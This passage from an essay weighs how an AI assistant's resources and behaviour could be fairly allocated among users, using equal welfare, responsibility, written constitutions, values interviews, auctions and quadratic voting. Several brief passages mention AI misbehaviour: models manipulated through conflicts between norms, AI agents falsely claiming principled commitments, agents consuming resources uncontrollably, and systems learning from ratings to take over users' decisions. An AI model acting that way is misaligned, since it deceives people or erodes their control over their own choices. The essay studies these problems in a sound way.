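To apply it, the employer has to predict preferences that Ben doesn't have yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems that try to infer what people would want if they were better informed, but consider this only a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something. When tastes drift, or someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, the new preferences are not necessarily better informed than the old ones, or the old than the new.

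Voorhoeve shows why this is a problem even for a perfect predictor. On a scale from 0 to 1, a struggling artist might rate the life of a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3, then rate it at 1 after becoming that banker. Both ratings could be fully informed, so the standard doesn't settle which to use. It wouldn't settle the case of Arneson's pill either. Ben's employer would face the same choice if Ben once dreaded becoming so demanding and is now proud of it.

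Voorhoeve therefore suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different views of life recognise as valuable. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who corrects preferences already relies on some outside standard. For example, somebody has to decide what counts as full information, because the preferences themselves don't determine that.

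### How Ben came by his taste

A responsibility standard discounts tastes that people chose, as equal opportunity for welfare would. If Ben's c was 1 until he trained himself to be demanding, the employer treats it as 1 and gives him and Ann 50 units each. This leaves Ben with a welfare of only 17, which he could have avoided. If instead he learned to need long answers under a manager who sent back every short report, the employer uses his actual c of 3 and gives him 75 units. As with Louis, the employer has to know how Ben acquired the taste and whether he could now get rid of it.

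Some cases look easy to judge, such as Cohen's example of people who buy their food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because they can't be bothered to walk to a street market. Cohen thinks making others pay for such wastefulness would exploit them. Ben's case would be much the same if he ordered forty pages because he couldn't be bothered to say which two he needed. But a taste he acquired half on purpose, in a job that encouraged it, is harder to judge.

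Cohen also jokes about the enquiries that equal welfare would require, imagining an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who asks whether someone is "unusually happy today". A responsibility test would be more intrusive than measuring welfare. After establishing that Ben was unhappy, the official would also have to ask when Ben started to dislike short answers and whether he had tried to stop.

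An AI assistant might not need to ask, because it could already have years of Ben's conversations, including his complaints about his old manager. This might make its judgement more accurate than an official's, but Ben told it these things to get help with his work, and it would now be using them to decide how much help he deserved. Once he knew this, he might complain about his old manager more often.

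Cohen replies that intrusion is a reason not to put equal welfare fully into practice, but doesn't show that welfare is the wrong thing to equalise. This is a good defence of a theory of justice, and it also protects Cohen's own view. It doesn't help a developer, who has to put something into practice. A developer could use a much cruder test, such as whether Ben ever reads past the second page of the reports he orders. That would catch waste without any enquiry into Ben's past, but it would miss a taste that he cultivated on purpose and now thoroughly enjoys.

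### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its users want, and it leaves hard choices to them. It respects the values behind their requests, which can matter more than the requests themselves, and it respects other people's preferences and values.

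The assistant still has to learn what Ben likes, but his preferences no longer define what counts as doing the job well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. A system that added up enjoyment would write them. A developer could instead give the copyright holders a veto, and then the users' claims about how much they enjoyed the stories would make no difference.

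Under this standard, the assistant would probably write Ben a long answer when his question needed one and a short answer otherwise, with an offer to continue when nobody was waiting. It would need to know what his work required and what Ann was waiting for, but not how satisfied he was or how he became so demanding.

The ideal of a good assistant is less helpful when Ann and Ben both have work that needs a long answer. A human assistant with two bosses would want them to agree on some rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its norms in the same way. If they can't agree, the system could follow norms they would hypothetically agree to. People could also use separate systems when doing so has little effect on anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences.

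Separate systems wouldn't give Ann and Ben any more computing time. A hypothetical agreement might help, but someone would have to work out its terms partly from what they say they want. Ben could then gain by exaggerating, as bargainers do when they misreport the shape of their welfare curves. For serious disagreements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another option, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This carries the same risk, because people would have every reason to object as strongly as they could.

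### What Ann and Ben could justify to each other

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued that AI needs principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes these principles from a person's instructions, intentions and preferences, including the preferences they would have under ideal conditions. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this argument into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

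They criticise two common views of what AI should aim for: doing what the user intends, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's actions to everyone it affects. For example, Ben's intentions are clear, and the assistant could be helpful and honest with him all day while Ann waited.

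Gabriel and Keeling propose that the principles should come from fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the role of such principles as mapping the proper scope of each party's claims. Ben wants long answers, but whether he has a claim to Ann's computing time depends on principles that he and Ann could both accept. They might agree that urgent work comes first, that they otherwise take equal turns, and that long answers run overnight. The assistant would then need to know these rules and which work was urgent, but not Ben's ratings or his past.

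*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose Ann's claim to a single overnight slot is twice as strong as Ben's. If she always gets it, his weaker claim counts for nothing. A lottery that gives him one chance in three reflects the strength of both claims. But it also gives him a reason to exaggerate, because his chance rises to two in three if he persuades the employer that his claim is twice as strong as Ann's.

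### Written constitutions

AI companies often put their standards in writing, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. *Constitutional AI Alignment* explains how Anthropic originally used written standards to train models. Developers write short statements about how the model should behave, and a language model uses them to judge answers during reinforcement learning. One early instruction was to choose the response that was "as harmless and ethical as possible".

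Ben's ratings play no part in this step, so he could rate every short answer at zero for a year without changing the reward. But if the company also trains on users' ratings, people can use those ratings to get around the filter.

Even if the constitution is the only source of reward, someone or something has to interpret it. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI instructed to be helpful might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. It is just as unclear whether being helpful means giving Ben two pages or forty.

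*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this room for judgement "alignment discretion" and compares annotators to judges. Principles inevitably conflict, and a choice between two answers doesn't show how the annotator weighed them. Ben can exploit this by arguing that a short answer is unhelpful or fails to respect his right to decide what he reads. Models may be easier to persuade than judges. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that language models are poor at resolving conflicts between norms, which leaves them open to manipulation.

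### Asking people for their reasons

Developers can make a standard less vague by finding out why people prefer what they do. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both possible replies ask what this means. Annotators preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only their choice might conclude that they liked detail. Ben's employer might similarly discover that he wanted politer answers, which cost no more than rude ones.

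Bell and colleagues use such reasons to write a constitution. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, a program groups similar principles, and the language model summarises each group. The method keeps the summaries that best predict which answers people preferred. It also adds broader principles from people's statements about how AI should behave, because worries about rare but serious harms seldom come up in ordinary conversations. In a survey, people strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one that a similar method had inferred from choices alone.

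Ben should gain little by repeating himself, because this method merges similar principles. It would also tend to drop a made-up reason that failed to predict anyone's choices. But Ben supplies both his reasons and his choices, so he can make them match. A group of people who did this together might get their principle into the constitution. The survey tested whether people liked the constitution, not whether they could manipulate it.

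Edelman and colleagues want developers to go further and use "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value. Such a model might require that a value be part of what someone considers living well, and not just a means to something else. It wouldn't prescribe which values people should have, just as a grammar doesn't prescribe what people say. One of its purposes is to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions.

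Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a method of this kind on 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Each participant discussed with a chatbot how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when they made such choices themselves, or asked about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" listing what mattered to them, and about 97% of participants reached this stage.

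Participants next read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. A ranking algorithm combined these votes to find the values that people considered wisest in each context. About 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest.

In such an interview, Ben would have to explain what he looks for in a long answer. He might mention evidence he can check himself and an honest account of what is still uncertain. Length would probably not appear on his card, because it is only a means to these things. Lovers of Berg likewise don't value the price of the tickets. The assistant might be able to give Ben both the evidence and the account of uncertainty in four pages.

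However, the method wouldn't exclude everyone with an expensive taste. Almost any taste could pass, as under Cohen's later theory. Louis could sincerely describe what he attends to when he tastes an old claret. Ben might say that he values doing full justice to a subject, and for some subjects that does take forty pages.

### When people inflate their reasons

If Ben stops being sincere, a standard changes what he has to exaggerate. Instead of claiming that short answers make him miserable, he can claim whatever would make his demand a good one under his employer's standard.

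| Standard | What Ben could falsely claim | What his employer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Informed preference | He has compared long and short answers carefully and still needs the long ones | Whether he still prefers the costly answers when he can't tell which they are |
| Responsibility | His old manager made him this way | Where he used to work, but hardly what he chose or knew at the time |
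| Role norms | His work requires long answers | The task, and what his clients have accepted before |
| Fair treatment of claims | His project is more urgent than Ann's | The deadline, and what would happen if he missed it |

The last two standards seem harder to exploit, because they depend more on facts that other people can see. They may also make better use of people's dislike of lying, because Ben would know he was lying if he made up a Friday deadline.

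Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" than slogans, because people learn what to pay attention to only by living by a value. As evidence that their method is robust, they report that participants whose opening messages were graded as ideological by a language model were just as likely as others to feel that their final values expressed what they cared about.

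This is encouraging about people who repeat slogans they haven't thought much about. It provides little evidence about people who set out to deceive, because none of the participants could win computing time by telling a good story about themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that deceivers would require other measures. Ben could also ask a language model to write his story, so he could describe a value convincingly without living by it. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to stop AI agents from falsely claiming principled commitments in negotiations.

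The liver waiting list is better evidence, because the people who reported to it had a great deal to gain. The list always had a standard that transplant centres didn't control, but until the 2002 reform they could produce the evidence it required by admitting patients to intensive care. So a standard outside the reporter's control isn't enough if the reporter can still manufacture the evidence.

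Reliable evidence may also leave out much of what matters. A blood test doesn't measure how much a patient is suffering, and a list of deadlines doesn't show how much Ann and Ben enjoy their answers. An employer who relies only on what is easy to check will be harder to fool, but will sometimes turn down people whose real needs are hard to prove.

### Who writes the standard

Ben could also try to change the standard. If he persuades the employer to count "in-depth research" three times as much as other work, he can get his 75 units without lying about himself. Edelman and colleagues warn that constitutions written in ordinary language are open to this sort of lobbying, because people with enough influence can have their own slogans added to the text. Even without lobbying, whoever writes the standard has power over everyone's claims.

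One reply is that somebody has this power under any design. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, a small group of paid contractors compares answers, following instructions from an even smaller group of employees. Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can ask people about every possible pair of options, so whoever chooses the questions already needs some idea of what matters. If the standard is in writing, Ann can at least read it and object.

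That argument supports publishing standards, but it doesn't show that anyone has the right to impose them. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that constitutional AI, RLHF and crowdsourcing all fail to make an AI's answers politically legitimate when people reasonably disagree about morality. Gabriel and Keeling would reply that legitimacy must come from a fair process. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want standards that developers could justify to each person affected, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

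A fair process is hard to arrange. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participation could worsen existing inequalities, because some communities are better equipped than others to discuss and present their values. Li also cites research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. If a company writes its standard without such groups, even their honest claims may fail every later test.

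The organisers of a process can also influence its results, even unintentionally. In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the stories about people changing their values, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. A company could reduce the problem by having people with opposing views write the stories, though it would still choose the writers.

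Ann and Ben can probably settle their rules in one conversation. A company with millions of users has to rely on samples or representatives, and an ordinary user who wants longer answers has little chance of changing its standard. Organised groups have a better chance and more to gain. But a company changes its standard much less often than it collects ratings, and if it publishes each change and the reasons for it, other people can see who is asking for more and argue back.

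## Giving each person an equal budget of influence

Ben has a reason to exaggerate as long as his reports affect how much he gets. His employer could instead give him and Ann equal shares and let each decide how to use their own. Nobody would then have to judge whether Ben needs forty pages. Dworkin described a version of this resource-based design in the second part of his 1981 essay.

### Dworkin's auction

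Survivors of a shipwreck reach a desert island that nobody owns and want to divide everything on it equally. Giving everyone the same amount of every resource would leave a keen farmer with as much beach as a keen fisherman, so they auction the island instead. Everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to bid with, as Brown (2010) explains in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the survivors keep dividing the lots until the market clears (buyers want exactly what is for sale) and nobody wants to repeat the process.

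The result should pass the test of equal resources that Paul and Fred passed, which is that nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. Dworkin calls this the envy test, though it has nothing to do with the emotion. Giving everyone the same number of clamshells helps because they all face the same prices, so anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it.

Equal bundles can look very different. Course notes from Pomona College suggest that a tiny apartment in Manhattan could be worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming, because each one's value depends on how much other people would bid for it.

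Louis may spend his clamshells on claret and plovers' eggs. If other people want them too, he will pay a high price and have less left for everything else. He may well end up with less welfare than his neighbours, but Clayton points out that this is compatible with the envy test, as long as Louis would not rather have one of their bundles. A costly taste changes what people buy but doesn't get them more clamshells, whether or not they chose the taste.

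A division can pass the test and still be unfair, as Clayton also notes. Suppose Ann and Ben's employer gives each of them 50 units of computing time, all at three in the morning. Their bundles are identical, so neither can prefer the other's. But if only Ben works at night, Ann can fairly complain that the division suits him better. An auction that sold each hour separately would let her bid for time in the afternoon.

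Dworkin leaves people's talents out of the auction to avoid what he calls the slavery of the talented. In an example that Brown discusses, Adrian could earn a lot by farming, so other people would bid a lot for the right to his labour. If he wanted to write poetry instead, he would have to spend a large part of his clamshells on buying his own time. An AI company could make a similar mistake by auctioning control over the tone its assistant uses with Ann in private. She would have to spend part of her budget to keep Ben from choosing for her, even though he has no need for a say in it.

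### Prices for computing time

An auction improves on equal shares only when some units of computing time are more useful than others.

Suppose the employer has 60 units of daytime computing and 60 units of overnight computing, and gives Ann and Ben 100 points each to spend on them. A daytime unit is worth 2 to Ann and an overnight unit 1, while a unit of either kind is worth 1 to Ben. The market clears when all units cost the same. Ann then buys all the daytime units and has a welfare of 120, while Ben buys all the overnight units and has a welfare of 60.

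Ben now becomes impatient, and an overnight unit adds only 0.25 to his welfare. He bids for daytime units instead, which raises their price to twice that of overnight units. His budget buys 45 daytime units, which gives him a welfare of 45. Ann buys the other 15 and all the overnight units, for a welfare of 90.

Both have lost a quarter of their welfare, so Ben's taste has made Ann worse off after all. But she doesn't owe him compensation, whereas under equality of welfare she would. She had been getting daytime units cheaply because he didn't want them, and Dworkin thinks nobody is entitled to the prices that other people's old tastes produced.

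Economists call this kind of outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. *PDHCG* (2025), a paper on how to compute such equilibria, gives the standard formula. The computer looks for the division that maximises

budget 1 × log(welfare 1) + budget 2 × log(welfare 2) + …

With equal budgets, this is the rule that multiplies people's welfare, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so Ben still gains nothing by exaggerating the value of every unit. The formula finds the market outcome if, as in this example, doubling everything a person gets doubles their welfare. *PDHCG* adds that this outcome passes the envy test, that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, and that in large markets people have no reason to lie. The Wharton School has used a version of the method to allocate places in courses.

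In a market of two people, one can gain by lying. If Ann claims that a daytime unit is worth three times as much to her as an overnight one, the price of daytime units rises to three times that of overnight ones. Ben's budget then covers only 40 daytime units. Ann gets the other 20 and all the overnight units, so her real welfare is 100 instead of 90. Neither would swap bundles with the other, so the division still passes the envy test even though Ann bid dishonestly.

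The lie stops working in a larger group. Suppose there are 50 people like Ann, 50 like Ben, and 3,000 units of each kind. If one of the people like Ann lies about daytime units, the other 49 keep the price of those units at twice that of overnight ones. At that price the liar buys 45 daytime units, which are worth 90 to her, the same as she would have had by telling the truth. According to notes from a class at Pomona College, two people there showed that Dworkin's auction is vulnerable to strategic bidding, but did not establish how much this matters to his project. It seems to matter a good deal when two colleagues share an assistant, and much less when a whole company does.

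Prices also don't always determine who gets something that can't be split. If Ann and Ben would each spend all 100 of their points on the same hour, both can afford it at any price up to 100 points and neither can above that, so no price leaves just one buyer.

### Points for decisions about a model's behaviour

A chatbot's default tone also can't be divided among its users, so they all get the same one. A company could still give each user the same number of points to spend across several decisions of this kind.

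In an invented example, Ann and Ben disagree about an assistant's tone, the length of its answers and whether it lists its sources. Getting her way on these decisions is worth 7, 2 and 1 to Ann, in that order, and getting his way is worth 1, 5 and 4 to Ben. Each has 10 points to bid across the three decisions, and the higher bid wins each one.

| | Tone | Length | Sources | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
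|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's honest bids | 1 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Ann's honest bids | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Ann's strategic bids | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Ann gains nothing by claiming that all three decisions matter enormously to her, because she still has only 10 points. A budget stops this kind of inflation, whether her strong feelings are real or pretended. But it doesn't stop her from misdirecting her bids. Ben hardly cares about tone, so she can win that decision for 1.5 points and use the rest to take the decision about length from him, in which case she gains 2 and he loses 5.

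She has to guess his bids fairly well to do this. If Ben sees it coming, he can bid 1.3, 5.6 and 3.1 and keep both of his decisions. Ann can then respond, because whatever one of them bids, the other can find bids that win two of the three decisions. If they keep trying to outguess each other, their bids will reveal less and less about what they care about.

Outguessing people is harder when there are millions of them, but each user can then rely on what the others spend. If the company adds up everyone's points, and thousands of users are already spending theirs on shorter answers, Ann does better to spend hers on something else, even if she wants shorter answers too. The envy test can't detect this because all users get the same chatbot and have no separate bundles to compare.

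Dividing lots, as in Dworkin's auction, may help here. The company could let users ask it to split a decision, for example into the tone for work and the tone for casual conversation. Ann might then win one and Ben the other.

Points can also show how strongly people feel, which a majority vote can't do. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 100 users have 10 points each. If the 80 who find the information mildly annoying spend 1 point each to keep it out, and the 20 who need it spend 8 each to keep it in, it stays in by 160 points to 80.

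### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves that a budget covering enough decisions can make it in people's interest to be honest, even when there are only two of them. The result requires that nobody can predict which decisions the others will feel strongly about.

Their first example is a vote between two people who each care about the result either a lot (worth 2) or a little (worth 1). If they disagree, the group would like to side with whoever cares more, but both will claim to care a lot. When there are two decisions, the group can ask each person which one they care about more. Suppose Ann would gain 2 by winning the first and 1 by winning the second, and Ben the reverse. If they toss a coin for each decision, each expects to gain 1.5 in total. If each may mark only one decision as important, Ann wins the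 first and Ben the second, and each gains 2.

The general rule gives each person a budget of claims. Suppose a person is equally likely to favour either side of a decision, and to do so strongly or weakly. Over 100 decisions, they must report each of these four preferences exactly 25 times. The rule treats the reports as true and applies the group's chosen criterion, such as picking the option with the highest total value. If there are more than two people, it also checks for patterns across their reports that suggest coordination, and replaces the suspect reports with random ones.

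The number of strong claims Ann makes is fixed, so if she marks a weak preference as strong, she has to mark a strong one as weak. On average, she loses more on the second than she gains on the first. This holds because she expects Ben's reports to look the same on every decision, whereas in the example with 10 points she knew that he would bid low on tone.

The budget sometimes forces people to lie, because nobody has exactly 25 preferences of each kind. But the share of decisions this affects shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions cuts it to about a tenth. As K grows, people who are as truthful as their budget allows can get close to the welfare they would have if everyone were honest, whatever the others do, and groups that coordinate their lies gain less and less. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and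 Kattwinkel, 2022) later corrected the definition of being as truthful as possible, and the theorem still holds with a looser bound.

This is weaker than the exact strategyproofness of the issue-by-issue votes that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, but those votes ignore strength of feeling. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result also assumes that the decisions are copies of the same kind of problem, that a person's welfare is the sum of what they get from each, and that preferences are independent across people and across decisions. The designer has to know how common each preference is, and people have to be patient when the decisions come one after another.

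Preferences about an assistant are rarely independent in this way. Someone who wants long answers on Monday will usually want them on Tuesday. If Ben strongly favours one side in 60 of 100 decisions but may report this only 25 times, he has to misreport the other 35.

The theorem lets the designer give Ben a larger allowance of strong claims if he really feels strongly more often than Ann. But the designer would need some way to know that, and relying on Ben's past reports would again give him a reason to seem passionate about everything.

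### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl popularised, gives each person an equal budget of credits. Casting v votes on one decision takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. The designer doesn't need to know how common each preference is.

The square makes each additional vote on the same decision more expensive, at roughly 2v credits. People spend their credits best when the last credit does them equally much good on every decision. If u is how much someone cares about a decision, and p is the chance that one more vote will change the result, they should therefore cast

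votes = constant × p × u

When p is the same for every decision, people's votes are proportional to how much they care. If every vote used up the same amount of the budget, a person in a large group would do best to put their whole budget on the decision with the highest p × u, and the company would learn very little about how much they care about the other decisions.

With 54 credits, Ann could cast 7, 2 and 1 votes on tone, length and sources, because 49 + 4 + 1 = 54. Ben's honest votes would be about 1.1, 5.7 and 4.5. If Ann knew this, she could again win both tone and length by casting about 1.2, 5.7 and 4.4, with slightly more than Ben on length. Quadratic voting encourages honesty only when people can't tell where their votes would make the most difference. It also relies on people acting alone. Suppose four users each care about a different decision. With 100 credits, each can cast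 10 votes on their own decision. If they agree to each spend 25 credits on each of the four decisions, every decision gets 20 votes.

Some versions of quadratic voting charge money instead of credits. This lets people who care more about everything buy more votes, but it favours the rich for the same reason that Sun and colleagues' proposed payments do.

### Food banks that bid with shares

The largest working example of such a budget is at Feeding America, a US nonprofit that passes on about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to 210 regional food banks. Until 2005, the food banks waited in a queue. When a food bank's turn came, it had a few hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and it lost its turn either way. Prendergast, an economist who helped design the budget system that replaced the queue, writes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that the Idaho Food Bank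 was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

Since 2005, food banks have bid for truckloads with "shares", an artificial currency that they can't exchange for money. In two auctions every weekday, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner spends the shares it bid. At midnight, the spent shares go back to all the food banks in proportion to a measure of need, which is roughly the number of poor people in each area. So food banks have unequal budgets, but there are about as many shares for each poor person in Idaho as in Los Angeles.

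Feeding America used to treat all food as equally valuable. In the auctions from 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. A quarter of the food banks took less than half the pounds the old system would have given them, and another quarter took twice as many. The food banks that bought mostly cheap food tended to have few other sources. They ended up with 66% more of the cheaper kinds and 10% more of the expensive kinds than under the old system, partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent.

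Donations also rose by over 50 million pounds in the first year. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* puts the increase around the time of the change at roughly 100 million pounds, though some of it may have had other causes. Some of the added food came from the food banks themselves, which could now sell their surplus to each other for shares. John Arnold, a food bank director who called himself a socialist and told Prendergast he was against the idea, became one of the system's most enthusiastic users. The twice-daily auctions were still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

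Under this system, a food bank can't get more shares by saying its clients would be miserable without cereal. If it wants cereal, it has to give up a lot of produce. It could ask a committee for extra shares, but by 2017 no food bank had done so.

This doesn't show that food banks bid honestly. A food bank that would pay 5,000 shares for a truckload may bid 4,000 if it thinks nobody else will go above 3,900. Prendergast wanted winners to pay only the second-highest bid, which would have reduced the incentive to underbid, but the others on the design committee preferred the simpler rule that winners pay what they bid. The records contain only bids and purchases, so they can't show how often food banks misdirected their shares as Ann misdirected her points.

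Prendergast gives two main reasons for the system's success. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses an auction can soon try again. Food banks also expect to exist for a long time, so they have a reason to save shares. People who use an office assistant every day are in quite a similar position. But a company may change its chatbot's default behaviour only a few times a year, and a user who might cancel next month has little reason to save points for the next change.

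### Budgets in current AI research

Equal budgets of computing time would be fairly easy to introduce because AI companies already count tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. With equal budgets, that student would have used up only their own share. The paper also warns that AI agents can use resources uncontrollably, for example by talking to each other endlessly. This is a reason to give each person one budget for all their agents. If each agent had its own budget, Ben could get more computing time by starting more agents.

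Research on who decides a model's behaviour has mostly considered rules other than equal budgets. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends the theory of multi-winner voting as a way for the public to control an AI constitution. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for "population-proportional alignment". If a group's influence depends on its size, its members can gain influence by seeming more numerous, but not by feeling more strongly.

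In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents that simulated people with different views discussed how to govern AI. When they could write any policy they liked, they agreed at the earliest possible round in each of 1,000 deliberations. When they then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data, the results varied more and some agents risked being dissatisfied. This suggests that a budget can reveal disagreements that vague wording hides. But the agents divided one budget together, whereas Dworkin's survivors each have their own, and simulated people may not bid as real people would.

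### Heath's objection

The philosopher Joseph Heath (2004) argues in *Dworkin's auction* that Dworkin misunderstands how auctions work. Heath sees no conceptual connection between the auction and the envy test, though Dworkin makes them seem to belong together. He also argues that Dworkin's results depend on far more idealised conditions than Dworkin realises, so they don't support Dworkin's presumption in favour of markets.

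Heath seems right that an auction and the envy test don't always go together. Identical shares of computing time pass the test without any auction, and an auction can produce a result that fails it. One food bank might pay 5,000 shares for a load of pasta at noon, and another might pay 2,000 for a similar load at four o'clock. If they had equal budgets, the first would prefer the second's bundle. The argument that anyone could have bought their neighbour's bundle works only if everyone faces the same prices. The envy test comes from economics. An *Editors' Note* to Varian's *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* (1985) credits it to Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, and Varian writes in the essay that economists had already examined many of Dworkin's ideas.

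But Heath also thinks equality of resources doesn't require these commitments. Someone who wants equal shares can therefore give up the auction. Ann and Ben's employer could split the computing time in half and let them trade if one prefers to work at night.

The point about idealised conditions is a bigger problem for an AI developer. The auction requires honest bids, common prices and people who know what they will want. If Ben has to spend a year's points in January, he may discover in June that he spent them on the wrong things. Smaller weekly budgets would reduce this problem but would make it harder to save for something important.

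### More accounts, more points

A company that gives points to anonymous accounts can't tell how many people are behind them, whereas Dworkin's survivors can see everyone on the beach. Suppose Ben, one of the 100 people who share 5,000 units, opens nine extra accounts. The units are now split among 109 accounts, at about 46 each, so Ben's ten accounts get about 459. That is about three times what he got by claiming c = 3 under equal welfare, and he doesn't have to misreport his tastes to get it.

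Quadratic voting makes the problem worse, because Ben benefits even from dividing the same credits among several accounts. He can cast 10 votes on a decision with 100 credits in one account, but 20 votes if he splits those credits equally among four accounts.

An employer can prevent people from using multiple accounts to get extra budgets by giving one budget to each member of staff. Feeding America avoids this problem too, because it knows all its food banks. A public chatbot would have to check people's identities, which costs money, reduces privacy, and may exclude people without documents. Still, whether two accounts belong to the same person is a question of fact, and probably easier to settle than how much Ben suffers when an answer is short.

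### Unequal stakes

Equal budgets can also give too little influence to people who have far more at stake, because the way people spend their points shows what matters most to each of them but not whose concerns matter more. The students who needed the Pell Grant won because the other users had better uses for most of their points. If the chatbot's other decisions hardly mattered to those users, they might each spend 5 points on keeping the grant out, for a total of 400. The 20 students have only 200 points between them, so they would lose even if they spent everything.

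Saving points helps with part of this. The economist Alessandra Casella's "storable votes", which inspired Jackson and Sonnenschein's research, let people keep a vote they don't need now and use it later. That helps someone who cares a lot about one decision in ten, but not someone who has a lot at stake every time.

Feeding America handles unequal stakes by giving food banks unequal budgets. Smaller food banks can also borrow shares, as KRPS reports in *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025). A company could similarly give low-income students extra points on decisions about financial aid. It would then need evidence of who qualified, and other users would have a reason to pretend they did. But an income record is easier to check than a satisfaction rating, and once the company had set the budgets, nobody could increase their own by rating answers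 lower.

A blind colleague of Ann and Ben's may need more computing time than either of them to read the same documents. Dworkin deals with disability separately, through a hypothetical insurance scheme, because equal clamshells would leave someone like her worse off through no choice of her own. Her employer could find out how many extra units she needs to do the same work and give her those, without asking how satisfied she is.

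## Rewarding what people are able to do instead of what satisfies them

Suppose Ann and Ben's blind colleague, Cara, is cheerful and rates the assistant at 90 while the others rate it at 50, although she gets half as much done with it as they do. An employer who wanted everyone equally satisfied would take computing time away from her. This seems wrong even though nobody has inflated anything.

Cohen makes this point with Dickens's Tiny Tim. Tim can't walk, and an egalitarian would want him to have a wheelchair before finding out how miserable his legs make him. Learning that he is happy wouldn't change this. Equal opportunity for welfare doesn't justify the wheelchair any better than equal welfare does, because Tim's sunny temperament also gives him plenty of opportunity for happiness.

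Someone who cares only about welfare might reply that disabled people are usually worse off, and that checking each case would cost too much. Cohen finds this unpersuasive. He accepts that other people may be so miserable, and so easy to help, that their needs should come before Tim's, but he doesn't think Tim's happiness is in itself a reason to refuse him.

### Goods and what people can do with them

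One alternative is to count what people have, as Rawls does with primary goods. Tim's happiness then doesn't count against him, and a love of claret doesn't count in anyone's favour. Unfortunately, Tim's paralysis doesn't count either, so if he has an average income and the usual rights, he isn't among the least advantaged.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He proposed looking at their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do or be, such as getting around or being well nourished. By this measure, Tim has less than other people until he gets his wheelchair.

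Rawls replied that he did care about the capabilities people need to be normal, fully cooperating members of society. He would pay to restore sick people to that level if this didn't jeopardise other essential spending, but he wasn't sure his theory could cover people whose disabilities keep them below it permanently. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Andrew Williams adds that the standard is vague. It seems to cover a condition that prevents someone from working, but it's unclear whether it covers one that causes infertility.

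People can also be satisfied with chatbot conversations that may make them less able to judge and decide for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common severe problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users' feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got more thumbs-up than average. Some users may have wanted someone else to decide. Even so, a system trained on these ratings might well learn to take over more of people's decisions.

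### Measuring how much control a person has

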